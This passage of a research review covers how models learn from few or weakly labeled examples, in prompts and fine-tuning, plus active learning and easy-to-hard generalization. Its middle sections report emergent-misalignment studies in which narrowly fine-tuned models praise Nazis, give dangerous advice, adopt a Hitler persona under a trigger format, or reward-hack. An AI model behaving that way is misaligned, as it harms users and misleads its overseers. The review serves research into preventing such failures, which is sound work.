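Here $b$ is the logarithm of the odds the model initially gives the concept, which is negative for an unlikely concept. $\gamma$ is the strength of the evidence, and $\alpha$ is how quickly further examples lose value. If $\gamma$ is 1 and $\alpha$ is 0.5, a concept with a starting probability of one in 1,000 takes about 48 examples, and one that starts at one in a million takes about 191. If every example counted in full, the numbers would be 7 and 14. Overcoming the model's prior can therefore take many more prompt examples than a count of bits would predict.

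Results from a short prompt can also be a misleading guide to what a longer one would do. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) tested open models of 1 to 12 billion parameters with up to eight examples whose labels were flipped. On movie reviews, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 90.4% with no examples, 92.5% with eight correct ones and 47.4% with eight flipped ones. The paper concludes that prompts can't reverse what a label means to such models, because its "semantic override rate" was exactly zero. But that rate is always zero, because it counts only answers that match both the true label and its opposite, and no answer can match both. Eight flipped examples lowered the model's accuracy to roughly chance, and more might have lowered it further.

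More examples might also have stopped helping. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (Kossen et al., 2023) found that models only partly learned the new meaning of flipped labels, even when the prompt held as many examples as would fit. The model in Bigelow and colleagues' experiment could already produce the personas, which may be why a prompt could bring them out fully.

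Wrong labels do the most harm when the model can't do the task without examples. In *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026) had four small models infer an unknown arithmetic operation, or the meanings of made-up words, from a prompt. Corrupting a single example lowered accuracy by 16 points on average and by as much as 58. Accuracy still fell when the prompt contained seven correct examples and one corrupted one. When the corruption turned Qwen3-4B's right answer on the arithmetic task into a wrong one, the wrong answer followed the corrupted rule 81% of the time. An ideal learner who expected occasional mistakes would have followed the other seven examples.

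For the code company, this means an error in the prompt is less dangerous if the model already understands security holes. But if the model is applying an in-house rule it knows only from the prompt, the company needs to check every example.

### Plausible mistakes in current models

The best evidence on current models comes from *Rules of Thumb for Decision Models* (Bodner, 2026). Decision models are classifiers that take a text and a fixed set of answers and estimate how likely each answer is to be right. Bodner, an independent researcher, mainly tested one called Jev and repeated the key experiments on models from other companies, including OpenAI and Microsoft. For each new text, the prompt included the most similar labeled examples from a pool.

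With correct labels, these examples raised Jev's accuracy by 7.7 points. When 30% of the pool had random wrong labels, accuracy fell by 3.9 points. When the wrong labels instead came from classes easily confused with the right one, it fell by 7.0 points, and by an average of 12.6 on six other models. Four of those six then did worse than with no examples. The older finding that labels hardly matter doesn't hold here, probably in part because the examples resembled the text being classified. *Active Learning Principles for In-Context Learning with Large Language Models* (2023) had found that random labels reduce accuracy substantially when the examples are chosen for similarity.

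Bodner also took prompts with three correct examples and mislabeled or deleted one or more of them. Scores fell 13.2 points more when the wrong labels all named one rival class than when they named several. Deleting examples lowered scores by 13.1 points less than mislabeling them with different rival classes, so a supervisor who doubts a label should leave the example out.

A security verdict has only two options, so every mistake points to the same wrong answer. The novice's overflow errors would be worse. If the company shows the model the most similar labeled programs, a program with an overflow will bring up other programs with overflows, all of which the novice approved. The pool may be 90% correct while the most relevant examples for this program are all wrong. Bodner found that the examples still helped by 8.1 points with 10% confusable errors, but those errors were scattered randomly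 across the pool.

### Five weak labels, or five hundred

In 2023, Burns and colleagues tested weak supervision through prompts on seven language tasks, giving the strong student five examples labeled by the weak supervisor. Errors in those labels made the students do worse than they did with five correct ones. But for the largest students, five weak labels in a prompt worked about as well as, or better than, plain fine-tuning on weak labels for half a benchmark. Fine-tuning with the added confidence term still generally did better than prompting.

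This result probably overstates how well prompting works. As Burns and colleagues point out, similar questions and answers may have appeared in the models' pretraining data, which would make those tasks easy to bring out with a few examples. Knowledge of a task beyond human ability may be harder to bring out this way, because no human text demonstrates the task.

Prompting can also clean up weak labels. In *A transfer learning framework for weak-to-strong generalization* (2024), the strong model is given weakly labeled examples in its prompt, writes new answers, and is then fine-tuned on them. On mathematics problems, fine-tuning GPT-3.5-Turbo directly on the weak answers did not produce a student better than its supervisor, but fine-tuning it on the new answers improved its reasoning. The gains for GPT-4o-mini were limited.

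Current models accept very long prompts, so the company could paste in hundreds of the novice's verdicts. More examples can overcome a low prior, as the persona experiment shows, but they don't always help much. *MachineLearningLM* (2025) increased the number of examples from 8 to 512 on tasks where models classify rows of a data table. OpenAI's o3-mini gained about 1.8% overall but got worse between 64 and 512, while GPT-5-mini gained about 4.7%. A model trained to learn from long prompts gained over 15%, so the examples contained information that the general models failed to use.

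Where long prompts do help, the number of examples can matter more than how carefully they are selected. *Revisiting In-Context Learning with Long Context Language Models* (2024) found this on 18 datasets, which seems to favor the novice's labels because they are easy to collect. But a longer prompt also gives the model more mistakes to copy. If the novice is wrong on one program in ten, five verdicts chosen at random are all correct 59% of the time, while five hundred will include about 50 errors. In Halawi and colleagues' experiment, the damage from consistently false labels tended to grow as the number of examples rose to 40. Using a long prompt of weak labels to overcome the model's prior is therefore risky, because the prior may be protecting the model from the supervisor's mistakes.

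### When to use a prompt

Prompting is usually the better use of a few trusted labels when the model can already do the task and mainly needs to be told which version of it the company wants. In Bodner's tests with about five labels per class, adding examples to the prompt raised the score by 3.1 points. A small classifier trained on the same labels, without the large model, scored 7.5 to 7.9 points below the prompt. With 100 labels per class, the gap was about 2.5 points.

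The company might put ten of the expert's 50 verdicts in the prompt, with a written rule and meaningful label words, and keep the other 40 for testing. The ten should include programs that would get different verdicts under different plausible rules, such as neat code with an overflow and sloppy code that is safe. The company should leave out the novice's verdicts unless the expert has checked them. If the model needs to learn a new rule and ten good examples don't teach it, ten more may not be enough, and fine-tuning becomes more attractive. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) reports that fine-tuning works much better with flipped labels than prompting alone.

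The company can cheaply check whether the model is relying too heavily on its prior by running it on a few hundred unlabeled programs, with and without the examples, and comparing the verdicts. In Krishna Kumar's results, for example, 89.8% of Llama's answers on movie reviews with eight correct examples matched its answers with none, and accuracy rose by only 2 points. On a test of whether two questions mean the same thing, only 34.9% of answers stayed the same, and accuracy rose from 40.6% to 78.4%.

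High agreement is harmless if the model was already right, but it is a warning sign if the expert's examples were meant to correct a particular mistake and the verdicts on that kind of program don't change. The company can then swap the labels in the prompt. If the verdicts still don't change, the model isn't using the labels, and its good score on ordinary programs comes from what it had learned before it was given the examples.

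Relying on the prior can also cause problems later, when the company updates the model. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) tested requirements that a prompt either stated or left out. Models often met the unstated requirements anyway, but not consistently from prompt to prompt, and performance on them was almost twice as likely to get worse after a model update. A prompt that never mentions overflows may work today because the model happens to look for them, then fail after the next update even with the same ten examples.

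## Fine-tuning on a few examples

If ten good examples in the prompt don't correct the model's verdicts, the company can fine-tune the model on them instead. The change lasts, and the examples no longer take up space in every prompt. But the change is harder to inspect, because a few examples can fit many rules and fine-tuning may strengthen any of them.

### What an update strengthens

During fine-tuning, the training program processes the examples in small batches. For each batch, it calculates how to change each weight to make the given answers more likely, then moves all the weights slightly in that direction. Each update is called a step, and one run through the whole set of examples is called a pass. The learning rate sets how far the weights move at each step.

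Fine-tuning trains a model to rely most on features it already represents strongly. For example, a tiny model might score how insecure a program is by multiplying two features by two weights, which start at zero, and adding the results. For every insecure program in the training set, the "sloppy" feature is 3, the "unchecked multiplication" feature is 1, and the correct score is 1. For the safe programs, both features and the correct score are 0. Each training step changes a weight in proportion to its feature, so the sloppiness weight grows three times as fast. It also multiplies a feature three times as large, so after training, sloppiness supplies 90% of the score. A neat program with the unchecked multiplication scores only 0.1.

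More passes over the same examples would not change this, but adding one program that is sloppy and safe would. The only weights that fit every example would then be 0 for sloppiness and 1 for the multiplication.

In a language model, pretraining determines how strong each feature is. Large networks are more complicated than this example, and the learning rate, the number of training passes and the wording of the examples can also affect which rule they learn.

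### The same data in a prompt and in training

A model may generalize differently from the same data depending on whether it reads the data in a prompt or trains on it. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) tested this with made-up facts that could not have been in Gemini 1.5 Flash's pretraining data. One dataset had 3,600 sentences about fictional celebrities. For some celebrities, the name always came before the description, and the test gave the description and asked for the name. With the dataset in its prompt, the model was nearly always right. After fine-tuning, it was almost never right, because it tended to choose names that had come at the end of training sentences.

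The gap between prompting and fine-tuning was smaller on other tests. Prompting did much better on syllogisms and somewhat better on reversed comparisons between nonsense animals. On a larger set of connected facts about 110 invented categories, fine-tuning beat chance even on reversals, perhaps because the model could also work out the answer from related facts. Prompting was still moderately better, although the prompt held only an eighth of the documents. When the training data gave only one fact about a category, prompting had almost no advantage.

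Lampinen and colleagues also taught the model an invented procedure for transforming formulas and varied the number of distinct examples. Prompting did better with few examples but hardly improved with more, while fine-tuning kept improving. A smaller Gemini model did worse with prompting than with fine-tuning on some tests, so the advantage of prompting depends on the model.

Combining fine-tuning with in-context learning often gave the best results. A model read the data in a prompt and wrote rephrasings of it and statements that follow from it, which were then added to the fine-tuning set.

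The reversal failures matter more for written rules than for the company's verdicts, since the model answers the same question about each new program as in the training examples. A model fine-tuned on a note that a certain function never checks its input size may not name that function when someone asks which functions skip the check. The company could have the model write out such consequences of the notes, ask the expert to check a sample, and train on the consequences too.

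However, fine-tuning does not always have narrower effects than examples in a prompt. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, cite experiments where prompts with examples of bad medical or security advice made 2 to 17% of answers to other questions misaligned, meaning harmful or hostile to people. Prompts with examples of insecure code did not have this effect, but fine-tuning on insecure code can have it.

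### How insecure code changed a model's character

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests with answers that contained security holes. The users had not asked for insecure code, and the answers did not warn them. The resulting model sometimes praised Nazis or gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with code. The team called this discovery emergent misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein point out that 20% of the model's answers were misaligned on eight questions the team had picked for their interesting results, but only 6% were on 48 preregistered questions. Quanta Magazine (2025) reports that the model rated its own alignment at 40 out of 100 when asked.

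*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes two controls in the original experiment. One trained models on secure code, which did not produce broad misalignment. The secure and insecure sets are only loosely matched, however, because the secure set shares fewer than 5% of its requests with the insecure one, according to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026). The other control kept the insecure answers but changed the requests so that users asked for vulnerable code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. Models trained on this set also showed almost no broad misalignment, though *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) found that they wrote insecure code about as often as models trained on the original set.

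The 6,000 answers therefore taught the same skill in both cases, but the wording of the requests determined what else the model learned. Putting security holes in a program is malicious when done secretly to a stranger, but helpful when a teacher asks for them. The educational wording did not remove the effect completely. When Dubiński and colleagues put their test questions in a similar classroom setting, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, compared with 0.3% for GPT-4o.

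The likely explanation is that the model had already learned to imitate villains in pretraining. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) split GPT-4o's internal activity into separate features and looked for those that fine-tuning had strengthened. One was most active on pretraining text in which morally dubious characters speak. Turning it up made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and turning it down suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) traced similar features in open models to web stories about villains and domination. "Act like a villain" corresponds to the large feature in the tiny model. Strengthening it makes all 6,000 answers more likely at once and affects everything else the model says.

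The broad rule also seems hard to avoid by adjusting the training. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules. None produced a model that fit the advice equally well with much less broad misalignment. Misalignment generally rose as the model fit the training data better.

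Lowering the learning rate had a larger effect in Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments. At 3% of the default rate, GPT-4o kept 97.7% of its performance on the insecure-code task and lost 76.5% of its misalignment. Cundy (2025), in *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?*, varied the size of the adapter, a small set of extra weights that developers often train instead of the full model. Misalignment peaked at intermediate sizes, so the number of trainable weights also matters.

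### Other narrow sets with broad effects

In late 2026, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* listed 41 fine-tuning datasets that researchers had reported to cause emergent misalignment. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI wrote 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers to them. Wrong answers in every field produced broad misalignment, and more of it than insecure code did. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly stronger effect than absurd ones, so a supervisor who catches only the absurd answers would miss the slightly more harmful ones.

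A supervisor can cause this by rewarding bad answers, without writing any. Wang and colleagues also trained the reasoning model o3-mini by reinforcement learning, with a grader that rewarded incorrect responses, and found misalignment in many fields. A weak supervisor who reliably approves a certain kind of bad answer gives a similar but much less consistent signal.

Some of the fine-tuning sets are small and contain nothing harmful. Betley and colleagues later fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 208 obsolete names of American birds, and it took on a broadly 19th-century manner. In another experiment, they mixed 90 harmless personal details that matched Hitler's biography, such as a fondness for Wagner, with 3,000 ordinary examples. The resulting model could identify as Hitler and give misaligned answers when a question used the same formatting instruction as the 90 personal details.

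Other results make the effect look less general. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code, and only two, each with more than 200 billion parameters, became misaligned in both of their training runs. All 12 became misaligned when fine-tuned on reckless medical advice, but this is less surprising because many of the test questions were about harm and safety. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports that rewriting the same content as code, chat or requests for advice also changed the strength of the effect.

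Fine-tuning on harmless content may also produce low rates of misalignment. *Position* (2026) reports that after fine-tuning on unusual aesthetic preferences, 54 of a model's 918 coherent answers (5.9%) counted as misaligned, slightly more than the 4.0% another team measured after training on insecure code. Researchers who find a misalignment rate of a few percent therefore need a control set of odd but harmless examples before they can attribute it to harmful content.

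The main danger for the code company is training the model to write code on programs that the novice approved. If the novice approves every program with an overflow, the training set will include some insecure programs as examples of good answers. In datasets of 6,000 examples, Wang and colleagues first saw misalignment when 75% of the code was insecure, or when 25% of the health advice was wrong. A novice who is wrong about one program in ten is below both levels, but those tests used ordinary questions. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mix of helpful chat and 20% insecure code. It gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions less than 0.4% of the time, but the rate was 22.3% when a prompt asked it to format its answers as Python text.

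### How many benign examples reverse it

The effect can be reversed quickly. Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o they had trained on insecure code and fine-tuned it on secure code, four examples at a time. After 35 steps, or 140 examples, 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. Elsewhere the paper gives the number of examples as 120 or 200, so the result supports only a range of between 100 and 200. Correct health advice worked nearly as well, leaving 0.5% of answers misaligned.

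Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) at first needed even fewer examples. In *An Emergent Mirage*, they trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice and then on safe advice, and misalignment fell sharply within 40 examples. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared. The model may have been learning to write longer answers, with better behavior as a side effect.

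The number of examples needed also depends on how thoroughly the model is tested. Dubiński and colleagues took models trained on insecure code and fine-tuned them on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 examples of helpful chat. After 10,000 examples, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 0.41% of its answers were still misaligned when the prompt resembled the coding data. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers under the same prompt.

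Fixing other faults takes different amounts of data. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) collected about 1,400 training methods devised by AI agents and compared the sizes of their datasets. The median dataset had about 300 examples for social bias, 1,000 for reward hacking (getting a high score by cheating on the task) and 2,800 for hallucination. Methods that used more data did not reliably score higher.

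### When correct examples sharpen the wrong rule

*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) shows that correct examples can strengthen an unwanted behavior. In one experiment, small models were trained on 600 examples in which a user called Michael asked for the name of a bird and got an obsolete one. The models then took on a 19th-century manner in at most 10% of their answers to Michael. When Clarke and colleagues added 20,000 requests from other users, answered with bird names still in use, the rate for Michael rose above 70%, while answers to other users remained mostly modern.

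The tiny model from earlier shows how this could happen. The large feature is "someone is asking for a bird" and the small one is "the user is Michael". In the first dataset they always occur together, so the model links the old-fashioned manner mainly to bird questions and shows little of it in other conversations. The added examples contain bird questions without the manner, which leaves the name as the only feature that explains it. The model learned about overflows from a sloppy but safe program in the same way. Such contrasting examples make a conditional rule clearer to the model, even if nobody wants it to learn that rule.

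Clarke and colleagues found the same pattern in several other settings, including an image classifier. In an experiment with lists of numbers, training on the original examples for the same number of steps did not reproduce the effect, so the extra training was not the cause. The contrast had to be close, since general instruction data had no effect in the bird experiment and a weaker effect in one on reward hacking. The language models were small, and the team built the harmful data for the experiments. In earlier studies by other researchers, clean data weakened unwanted behavior, confined it to certain prompts or made no difference, so this effect is a risk to test for but does not always occur.

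The company could have a similar problem. Suppose it has 5,000 of the novice's verdicts, including many that wrongly call overflows safe, and adds several hundred correct verdicts on programs that don't multiply sizes. The model could then learn to judge well in general but still call a program safe whenever it sees an unchecked multiplication. This is an inference from Clarke and colleagues' results, since they did not test labels from a weak supervisor. Adding correct verdicts on programs with unchecked multiplications should help, because those verdicts directly contradict the novice's rule.

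### Distinct examples, steps and diversity

Reports that a model learned something "from 300 examples" often conflate the number of distinct examples, the number of training steps and the variety of the examples. The number of steps is the number of examples times the number of passes over them, divided by the batch size. In Schreiber and Goldstein's runs, most models learned to write insecure code well before they became broadly misaligned. But the models saw each example only once, so later checkpoints had taken more steps and seen more examples, and either could have caused the broad misalignment.

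Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, come closest to separating the two. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model for one pass on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, after which about 45% of its answers were misaligned. Training on a random 5% of the set (295 examples) had at least as strong an effect, while training on 1% (59 examples) had little. However, with a batch size of 16, 59 examples give only about four steps, and the learning rate normally took ten steps to reach its full value, so training had hardly started when the run ended.

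The team then repeated the examples so that every run had as many training steps as the run on the full set. The 59 most influential examples now produced most of the misalignment, and the 59 least influential produced barely any. So 59 examples can be enough, given enough steps, but the result depends heavily on which 59 are used. To find the most influential ones, the team first had to train a model on the full set and measure how each example related to its bad answers. The most influential examples also differed between model families.

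Diversity can stay the same while the number of examples grows. Lampinen and colleagues' 1,000 training sentences about nonsense animals contained only 100 comparisons, each written with ten different openings. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a way to vary diversity without changing the number of examples, by pairing one set of harmful requests with four sets of safe answers: a single fixed refusal, ten refusals chosen at random, a model's own safe answers, and those answers rewritten in ten styles. The answers differ in length between sets, however, and Rao and colleagues' experience suggests matching length too.

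The company can vary the three quantities one at a time on public programs whose security holes are already known, which saves the expert's verdicts for the real task. With a batch size of 8, the runs might look like this:

| What varies | Distinct programs | Steps | Kinds of security hole |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Distinct examples | 50, 100, 200, 400 | 400 | 10 |
| Steps | 200 | 50, 100, 200, 400 | 10 |
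| Diversity | 200 | 400 | 1, 3, 10 |

In the first row, the model makes 64 passes through the 50 programs and eight through the 400 programs. Every set should have the same share of insecure programs and a similar mix of lengths and programming languages. In the second row, each number of steps needs its own run if the learning rate falls during training, because a checkpoint from the middle of a long run has not been trained at the final, lower learning rates. Each setting needs at least three runs with different random seeds, since three of the models in Schreiber and Goldstein's study became misaligned in only one of their two runs.

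The test should include kinds of security hole that were absent from training, neat programs with holes, and sloppy programs without them. A few dozen unrelated questions, asked both plainly and in the format of the training data, would show whether the model has learned something broader than intended.

If the score rises with training steps but hardly with the number of distinct programs, the company can train for longer instead of buying more labels. If it rises mainly with the number of kinds of hole, the company should next label programs with kinds missing from the set. If in every run the model still passes neat programs that have holes, the company should next label more programs like these.

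## Choosing which examples to label

The company wants the expert to label neat programs that have holes, but it can't search its unlabeled code for them because finding holes is what it is training the model to do. It can still look for programs where the model is unsure, or where plausible rules give different verdicts, and send those to the expert first. Researchers call this active learning.

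Suppose the model could have learned either "is exploitable" or "looks sloppy", and the two rules agree on 95% of the unlabeled programs. If the expert labels 20 programs at random, the chance that the rules disagree on at least one of them is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64%. Raising that chance to 99% takes 90 labels, but the expert has time for only 50. If the company can find a program on which the rules disagree, one correct label is enough. Finding one saves more labels when such programs are rarer. If the rules agree on 99% of the unlabeled programs, random labeling needs 459 labels for the same 99% chance.

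### Selection procedures

The simplest method is uncertainty sampling. The developers train the model on the labels they have, run it on the unlabeled pool, and record the probability it gives to its most likely answer for each program. They label the programs where this probability is lowest, which means closest to 50% when there are two possible verdicts, then add them to the training set and repeat. The method will miss programs that the model is confidently wrong about.

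Diversity sampling selects unfamiliar examples, regardless of confidence. The developers turn each program into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar programs close together. They then label the program that is farthest from its nearest labeled neighbor, and repeat. This suits a task with many different kinds of hole, but it can waste labels on programs that are merely odd.

A third method is to request labels where candidate models disagree. The developers keep every candidate that fits the labels so far. If all the candidates classify a program the same way, the developers accept that classification without requesting a label. Otherwise, they request one and discard the candidates it contradicts. Nobody can list every candidate for a large model, but *Active Learning from Weak and Strong Labelers* (Zhang and Chaudhuri, 2015) describes a shortcut. The developers train the model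 twice, forcing it to classify the new program as insecure in one run and safe in the other. If both versions fit the existing labels about equally well, those labels don't determine whether the program is safe, so it is worth requesting a label for it.

### Where active learning saved labels

*Active Learning Helps Pretrained Models Learn the Intended Task* (Tamkin, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) tested uncertainty sampling on tasks where the training data left the intended rule unclear. In one, the model had to tell land birds from waterbirds. The background matched the bird in 95% of the training photographs, so a model could do well in training by looking only at the background. In the test, half the backgrounds didn't match. The team started with 40 labeled photographs and added 320 more, five at a time.

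| Task | What made it ambiguous | Accuracy gain over random choice | Reduction in labels needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Land bird or waterbird | Background usually matched the bird | 11 points | 5 times fewer |
| Species in camera-trap photographs | Test cameras in new locations | 9 points | 1.8 times fewer |
| Person in the photograph or not | People usually appeared with buildings | 2 points | 1.6 times fewer |
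| Star rating of an Amazon review | Test reviews by new reviewers | 1 point | 1.3 times fewer |

The last column compares how many labels each method needed to reach the final accuracy of random choice. On the bird task, most of the gain came from photographs whose background didn't match the bird, where accuracy rose by 25 points. Uncertainty sampling had picked a much higher proportion of these photographs than the pool contained, although nobody had marked them as mismatched. The advantage shrank when Tamkin and colleagues made mismatched photographs more common, as expected from the arithmetic above.

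The benefit of uncertainty sampling depended on pretraining. In the image experiments, it gave no benefit or did harm when networks started from random weights. On the bird task, a network without pretraining picked photographs with water in the background, regardless of the bird. A network has to represent both the bird and the background to be unsure about a waterbird on land, and pretraining seems to supply those features. The direct evidence for this explanation is modest. A simple classifier using the network's internal features identified the combination of bird and background 40% of the time with pretraining and 31% without, compared with 25% for guessing.

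*Plex* (2022), a study of large pretrained models, also found that pretraining made active learning work better on image tasks, with choosing uncertain examples almost always beating random choice. But the pretraining has to be relevant. In Tamkin and colleagues' preliminary tests on tumor slides and satellite images, which look little like the photographs in pretraining, choosing uncertain examples did no better than random choice and sometimes did worse.

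### Predictors that fit the same labels

The bird task made uncertainty sampling somewhat easier, because 40 random photographs include about two with the wrong background. If the first labeled photographs include no such exceptions, the model may learn to classify birds by background, with high confidence. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) tested this harder case in *Diversify and Disambiguate* by removing every mismatched photograph from the labeled set.

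Their method trains one network with two or more output heads that each make a prediction. Every head has to fit the labeled photographs. Training also pushes the heads' predictions on a separate set of unlabeled photographs toward statistical independence, so that knowing one head's answer reveals little about another's. Rewarding opposite answers wouldn't work, because a head could use the same feature as another head and reverse the answer. Training for independence can lead one head to rely on the bird and another on the background. The developers then label the photographs on which the heads differ most and keep the head that gets the most of them right.

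With two heads and 16 of these extra labels, the method classified 82.4% of photographs correctly in the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. Two independently trained networks reached 34.8%, because both tended to learn the easier rule. With four labels, the method also beat two fine-tuning methods that used 128. Labeling randomly chosen examples also worked, but less efficiently.

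The method is not always best. On a standard task with photographs of faces, where the misleading feature was only partly reliable, it scored 55% on the worst group. A rival method scored 81% when the developers could tune it using labels for the misleading feature, and 41% without those labels.

The code company could train two heads on the expert's first verdicts and show the expert the programs on which the heads disagree. Training the heads to give independent verdicts made sense in the bird experiment because about half of the unlabeled photographs had mismatched backgrounds. But if two rules agree on 95% of the company's programs, their verdicts are far from independent, and training the heads to be independent could produce rules that nobody would propose. The company would probably do better to collect a pool with more programs that are sloppy but safe or neat but complicated.

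### Language models and random choice

Recent tests on language models are less encouraging. In *Testing the Assumptions of Active Learning for Translation Tasks with Few Samples*, Flores, Spinoso di-Piano and colleagues (2026) tested six active learning methods for selecting examples, using three models and three language pairs. With 100 labeled sentences, these methods beat random choice in 7 of 54 comparisons, always by less than 2 points on a 100-point scale. At the 5% significance threshold they used, chance alone would produce about three wins. Results with 500 sentences were similar.

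To find out why, they fine-tuned models on 100 random sets of 100 sentences. Differences in uncertainty and diversity together explained only 5 to 15% of the variation in test scores. The order in which a model saw the sentences mattered more than which sentences they were. Sentences the model already translated well were also more useful for training, but the selection methods tended to avoid them.

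Results are similar for preference labeling, in which a judge picks the better of two replies. In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained four models of up to 7 billion parameters on pairs of their own replies. Judges did not consistently prefer the trained model's replies more often under active selection than under random selection, and each round of active selection took about 20 times as long. However, when a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model trained on randomly chosen pairs about harmlessness, some runs badly damaged its general abilities. With two of the judges, the average loss was about 10 to 12 points, and active selection almost eliminated it.

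This experiment tested only one selection method, and its choice of pairs may have been part of the problem. It first took the prompts on which the model was most uncertain, then the pairs of replies to which the model already gave very different scores. In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, Zhao and Jun (2026) argue for nearly the opposite. They recommend labeling pairs for which the model's estimated range for the difference in quality includes zero, even if that range is narrow. If the range is wide but entirely above zero, developers already know which reply is better. Zhao and Jun report that their approach needs fewer labels than existing active methods on both real and synthetic preference data. However, near-ties take many votes to label reliably, because people's choices between them are close to random. If people prefer one reply 55% of the time, it takes about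 270 independent votes for the majority to be right 95% of the time.

*LAUD* (2025) reports that active learning also improved a fine-tuned language model's precision by up to 12%, where precision is the share of the model's positive verdicts that are correct.

These findings are compatible if active learning helps mainly when a few rare examples separate the intended rule from a plausible rival. The bird task had such examples, and its test gave them half the weight. In ordinary translation, almost any sentence is useful for training, and no single sentence rules out a rival way of translating. The company's problem looks more like the bird task. Even so, it should compare active selection with random choice on public programs with known security flaws. It should score neatly written but insecure programs separately, because an average over ordinary code could hide the whole benefit.

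### Easy or hard examples

The company could also have the novice label only easy programs, where the verdicts are mostly right, and hope that the model will generalize to hard ones. Burns and colleagues tested this with correct labels. They fine-tuned models on 50,000 easy chess puzzles, with difficulty rated by how people had done on them. The models improved on puzzles somewhat harder than those in training, but on the hardest puzzles they did about as well as with no fine-tuning, or slightly worse. On language tasks, including harder examples generally raised accuracy, although large models trained on easy examples often did well.

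Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, were more optimistic. They trained or prompted models with easy questions, tested them on hard ones, and measured how much of the benefit of hard training data the easy data gave:

$$\text{supervision gap recovered} = \frac{\text{easy} - \text{none}}{\text{hard} - \text{none}}$$

Each term is the model's score on hard questions after seeing easy examples, hard examples or no examples. If these scores are 58%, 60% and 50%, easy examples recover 80% of the gap between no examples and hard ones. For Llama-2-70b, the share recovered was usually between 70% and 100% on science, mathematics and general-knowledge questions, with as few as ten examples in the prompt. Like the PGR, this share can be high even when the gain is small.

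Easy examples can even be the better choice if hard ones are harder to label. On high-school and college science questions, easy data gave better results on the hard test when 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard ones were wrong. But the easiest examples helped less. When the test was college science, eighth-grade questions in the prompt recovered 74% of the gap and third-grade questions recovered 57%. Hase and colleagues note that the test questions may have been in the models' pretraining data, and that people could check all the answers.

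Later work found weaker generalization. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) ranked the questions in six datasets by how well thousands of language models had done on them, then divided each dataset into ten difficulty levels. Models fine-tuned on one level improved mainly on nearby levels. On distant levels, they sometimes did worse than without fine-tuning.

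Part of the disagreement is about what "hard" means. Kordi and colleagues found that most human measures of difficulty, such as school grade, had little or no correlation with difficulty for models. The training method may matter too. In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026), models trained on simple versions of problems such as multi-step planning improved on complex versions under every method except plain fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning worked best.

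The company therefore shouldn't assume that programs the novice finds easy are also easy for the model. Their difficulty for the model may vary widely, which would help. But on easy programs that the novice labels correctly, a model that learned the intended concept would still give the same labels as one that learned to imitate the novice.

### Examples with an easy and a hard pattern

A weak supervisor may be able to teach a stronger model a pattern that the supervisor can't see. Suppose a program has both a password written into its code and an unchecked multiplication. The supervisor notices only the password and correctly labels the program insecure. The stronger model can see both flaws, so it may learn to associate the multiplication with that label. It could then flag a program whose only flaw is the multiplication.

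Shin, Cooper and Sala (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens*, divide examples into those with only an easy pattern, those with only a hard pattern, and those with both. They call the share with both the overlap density. In their theory, the supervisor can use only the easy pattern, so its labels are reliable for examples that contain that pattern and poor for those with only the hard one. The student has to learn the hard pattern from the overlapping examples, because easy-only examples don't contain it and hard-only examples are poorly labeled.

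Nobody has marked which examples overlap, so Shin and colleagues estimate it in two steps:

1. They treat the examples on which the weak supervisor has low confidence as hard-only.
2. Among the rest, they look for examples whose internal features closely match those of the hard-only group, and treat these as overlapping.

They tested this on 19 language datasets, with a supervisor of half a billion parameters and a student of 8 billion. The student's accuracy generally rose as they increased the share of overlapping examples in its training set. It could do worse than its supervisor when there were too few of these examples, but came close to a student trained on correct labels when there were enough.

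The same estimate can help a developer choose where to collect data. Shin and colleagues' algorithm samples each source once, then keeps drawing from the source with the highest value of

$$\text{estimated overlap density} + \sqrt{\frac{2\log T}{n}}$$

where $T$ is the planned number of rounds and $n$ is the number of times it has sampled that source. The second term is larger for sources it has tried less, so one unlucky sample doesn't exclude a good source. In a test with one source at 90% overlap and another at 10%, this beat random sampling on some datasets, but the team does not expect it to work everywhere.

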